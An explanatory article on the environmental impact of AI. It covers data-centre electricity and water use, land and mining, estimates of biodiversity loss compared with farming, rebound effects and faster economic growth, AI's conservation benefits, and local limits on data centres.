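The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres, which house the computers that run AI and much of the internet, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. This is about 1.7 billion gigajoules (GJ), or 0.3% of all the energy people use.

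Data centres built specially for AI probably used a little under a third of that electricity. In its full report, the IEA (2026) expects their electricity use to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Their use rose by 50% that year, compared with 17% for all data centres.

In the IEA's central projection, all data centres together use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Data centres would account for less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, because factories, electric cars and air conditioning will add more. The projections for 2035 range from 700 TWh, if people adopt AI slowly, to 1,700 TWh, if companies overcome shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections. Some American developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building their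 own gas-fired power stations.

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and the power stations that supply them evaporate more. De Vries-Gao (2026) estimates in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that AI used 312.5–764.6 billion litres in 2025. The range is wide because companies don't report AI separately from other computing. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici studied 472 large American data centres and traced about three quarters of their water use to electricity generation (Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*, 2026). Switching to wind and solar power, which need hardly any water, could therefore save more water than better cooling.

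Some published figures for AI's water use are about ten times higher because they count all the water that data centres and power stations withdraw, most of which flows back into rivers. *Making AI Less “Thirsty”* (2023) forecast that AI would withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027 but use up only 0.38–0.60 billion.

Data centre buildings take up little land. *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land-Use Footprints of Cloud Workloads* (2025) describes a way to measure their land use per unit of computing energy, but there is no reliable world total. Their power supply may need more space. A square kilometre of solar panels produces very roughly 70 GWh a year, so supplying 950 TWh a year would take about 14,000 km² of panels. Gas and nuclear power would need less land, and burning wood or crops would need far more.

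Mining is harder to assess. The IEA expects the capacity of data centres to grow by about 22 gigawatts a year until 2030. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, this growth would take about 600,000 tonnes a year, less than 3% of world mine production. But mines can do severe local damage. On the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, miners of tin, which electronics makers use in solder, have stripped forest and buried coral reefs in silt.

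### The cost in species

Shi and Ding (2026), in *BIRDS*, tried to estimate how much AI's electricity use harms other species. They ran openly available language models on three kinds of chip and measured the electricity each request used. They then estimated the greenhouse gases, air pollution and water use from that electricity, and converted these into species-years with standard factors. A species-year here means one species missing from an ecosystem for one year, whereas in extinction rates it means one species observed for one year. The loss can be local, so a species-year here does not imply an extinction.

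Shi and Ding estimate that processing 100 trillion tokens a day, about what Google processed in May 2026, would cause 0.85 species-years of damage per year. By the same method, about 94,000 passenger return trips by air between New York and London would do as much harm. More than 95% of the damage came from running the chips rather than making them, and most of it came through climate change.

This estimate is much too low for AI as a whole, because it counts only the electricity that chips use to answer text requests, and leaves out cooling, training models, and more demanding tasks such as making videos. Shi and Ding also give a figure for California's power grid, equivalent to 0.66 species-years per TWh. At that rate, the 150 TWh that AI sites used in 2025 would cause a loss of about 100 species-years, more than a hundred times the first estimate.

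Farming does far more damage. By the standard method behind these factors, every 1,000 km² of cropland accounts for nearly nine species-years of damage a year, so the world's 13 million km² would account for about 115,000, before counting pasture.

| Yearly pressure | AI or data centres | Farming |
|---|---|---|
| Water used up | 0.3–0.8 km³ (AI, 2025) | more than 1,000 km³ |
| Greenhouse gases | 33–80 million tonnes (AI, 2025) | about 12 billion tonnes, including forestry and land clearing |
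| Land occupied | about 14,000 km² (solar power for all data centres in 2030) | about 48 million km² |
| Species-years lost | about 100 (AI sites' electricity, 2025) | about 115,000 (cropland only) |

These figures are rough, but on each measure AI's direct impact is less than 1% of farming's. Even if it grew tenfold, it would still be less than 10% of farming's current impact.

World totals hide large differences between places. Shi, Shen and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Energy*, compared the effects of running the same model in six cities. Running it in Melbourne used the least energy but did nearly three times as much harm to biodiversity as running it in Frankfurt. Adjusted for local water shortages, its water impact in Melbourne was 47 times that in Kuala Lumpur. Choosing the site that uses the least energy can therefore be a poor way to protect nature.

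Their biodiversity measure also leaves out the land under the building, so a data centre on rare grassland scores the same as one on an old car park. Kauf (2026) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres American developers are building are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Most are therefore more likely to replace farmland than wilderness.

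### Rebound and faster growth

The larger effects probably occur outside data centres. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can do harm through the industries that adopt it, such as farming and oil. Oil and gas companies already use it in exploration and production. If AI makes deposits cheaper to find and extract, companies can profit from some they would otherwise have left in the ground.

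Greater efficiency can also increase the use of a resource. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Economists call this increase in use a rebound effect.

Suppose route-planning software cuts the fuel for a delivery from 10 litres to 8. A company that made 100 deliveries used 1,000 litres. If lower prices raise the number to 110, it uses 880 litres and saves fuel. At 125 deliveries it uses 1,000 litres again, and at 150 it uses 1,200. In general, if the energy per delivery falls by a share η, the saving disappears when deliveries grow by

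break-even growth = η / (1 − η)

which here is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

In *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that full adoption of AI in the American economy would save a little energy in commercial buildings but increase energy use in industry and freight. The net increase would be about 2.3 billion GJ a year, more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

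That result depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody has measured AI's rebound effect in these industries, so He and colleagues borrowed estimates from other technologies. At the midpoints of their ranges, AI makes freight about 20% more efficient but increases freight activity by about 70%, far more than the 25% that would cancel the efficiency gain. When they converted the borrowed estimates more cautiously, the total increase fell by half.

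In computing, use has grown faster than efficiency. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites Google's report that the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in one year. The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold improvement, AI sites could have done ten times as much of the same work with the same electricity, but their electricity use rose by half, enough to do 15 times as much.

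But not all of that growth is rebound. New models can do things older ones could not, and people would have wanted some of these even at the old prices. An AI agent working through many steps can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) notes that a direct rebound also requires elastic demand, meaning that people buy much more when the price falls. Demand for AI seems elastic, but demand for heating is less so, since few people would want an office at 30°C even if heating were cheap.

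AI could also make the whole economy grow faster. The IEA used estimates that AI will make the world economy 1.3–3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, and calculated that this would increase yearly energy use by 0.9–2.6% (6–19 billion GJ). Energy use would grow less than the economy because much of the growth would be in services, which need relatively little energy.

Growth could be much faster, however. One forecast cited by the IEA has output growing 18% a year if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The economy would then double about every four years. If the damage per dollar kept falling by 3% a year, about as fast as farming and forestry's impact on birds did between 2000 and 2011, total damage would still double in about five years. It would grow more slowly if people spent most of the new income on things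 that need little land or energy, such as software.

### Benefits so far

The IEA estimates that wider use of existing AI tools in transport, industry and buildings could save 13.5 billion GJ a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. Faster growth might add more or less than that, so the net effect could be a rise or a fall in energy use. The estimate assumes that companies everywhere can repeat what has worked in individual cases. In Chile, for example, AI forecasts up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard have helped the grid use more of its wind power.

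In 2021 Tara Slough and colleagues reported a randomised trial on forest loss in 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. Some communities, chosen at random, received satellite alerts when a machine-learning program detected new clearings, and the project trained and paid residents to check the alerts. These communities lost 52% less forest than the others in the first year and 21% less in the second. The trial tested the alerts together with the paid patrols, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the alerts.

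Elsewhere, AI has mostly improved monitoring. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used it to detect ships in satellite images and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. In 2018 Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a program on 3.2 million wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. It could label 99.3% of them as accurately as human volunteers, although such programs often do worse in places they were not trained on. Neither study measured whether more animals survived as a result.

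The evidence on crops is even weaker. A project in the Indian state of Telangana gave about 7,000 chilli farmers AI-based advice and other digital services, and their yields reportedly rose by 21%. The project did not choose the farmers at random, so better weather or more capable farmers could explain part of the gain.

### What decides the effect on nature

In fishing, the same tool can help or harm. Suppose AI lets a fleet find fish twice as fast. If the law limits the catch to 1,000 tonnes and inspectors enforce it, the fleet catches the same 1,000 tonnes in half the time and burns less fuel. Without a limit, it can stay at sea and catch up to 2,000 tonnes. In the hunting model described earlier, AI has doubled h, the share of prey each hunter kills, and only the law keeps the total kill from rising.

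On land, too, software that finds good soil could help farmers grow more on existing fields or show them which forest to clear next. AI could also make illegal clearing cheaper to detect, but, as in Brazil, detection does little to reduce clearing unless the government enforces the law.

Unlike farming and fossil fuels, AI does not directly increase the number of people who need food. Its effect on land would come mainly through what people buy and how they produce it. If AI brings only a few percent of extra economic growth, diets and farm yields will probably matter much more for wildlife than that growth does. If it brings growth of 18% a year, even good rules might not be enough to limit the damage.

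### Limits on data centres

Most of the public response so far concerns the data centres themselves. Opponents worry about electricity prices and the local environment. They blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count that the IEA cites. Some governments have set limits too. Ireland, for example, required new data centres to have on-site power generation before they could connect to its grid.

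Other governments encourage the construction of data centres. At least 37 American states offered them tax incentives in late 2025, and EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs* notes that very few policies regulate the centres' emissions or water use.

A local ban can protect a river, field or neighbourhood, but the developer may build somewhere else. After Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, developers built many across the border in southern Malaysia. Moving a project can increase the harm if the new site has less water or a dirtier power grid.

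Schön and colleagues propose broader rules under which developers would assess a model's environmental risks, including indirect ones, before releasing it or using it on a large scale, and independent experts would check the results. Such assessments could cover rebound effects, but these are hard to predict for a model that people may use for almost anything.

Restrictions on data centres also do little to control what people do with AI. If a county in Indiana refuses a data centre, a logging company in Borneo can still use AI that runs somewhere else.
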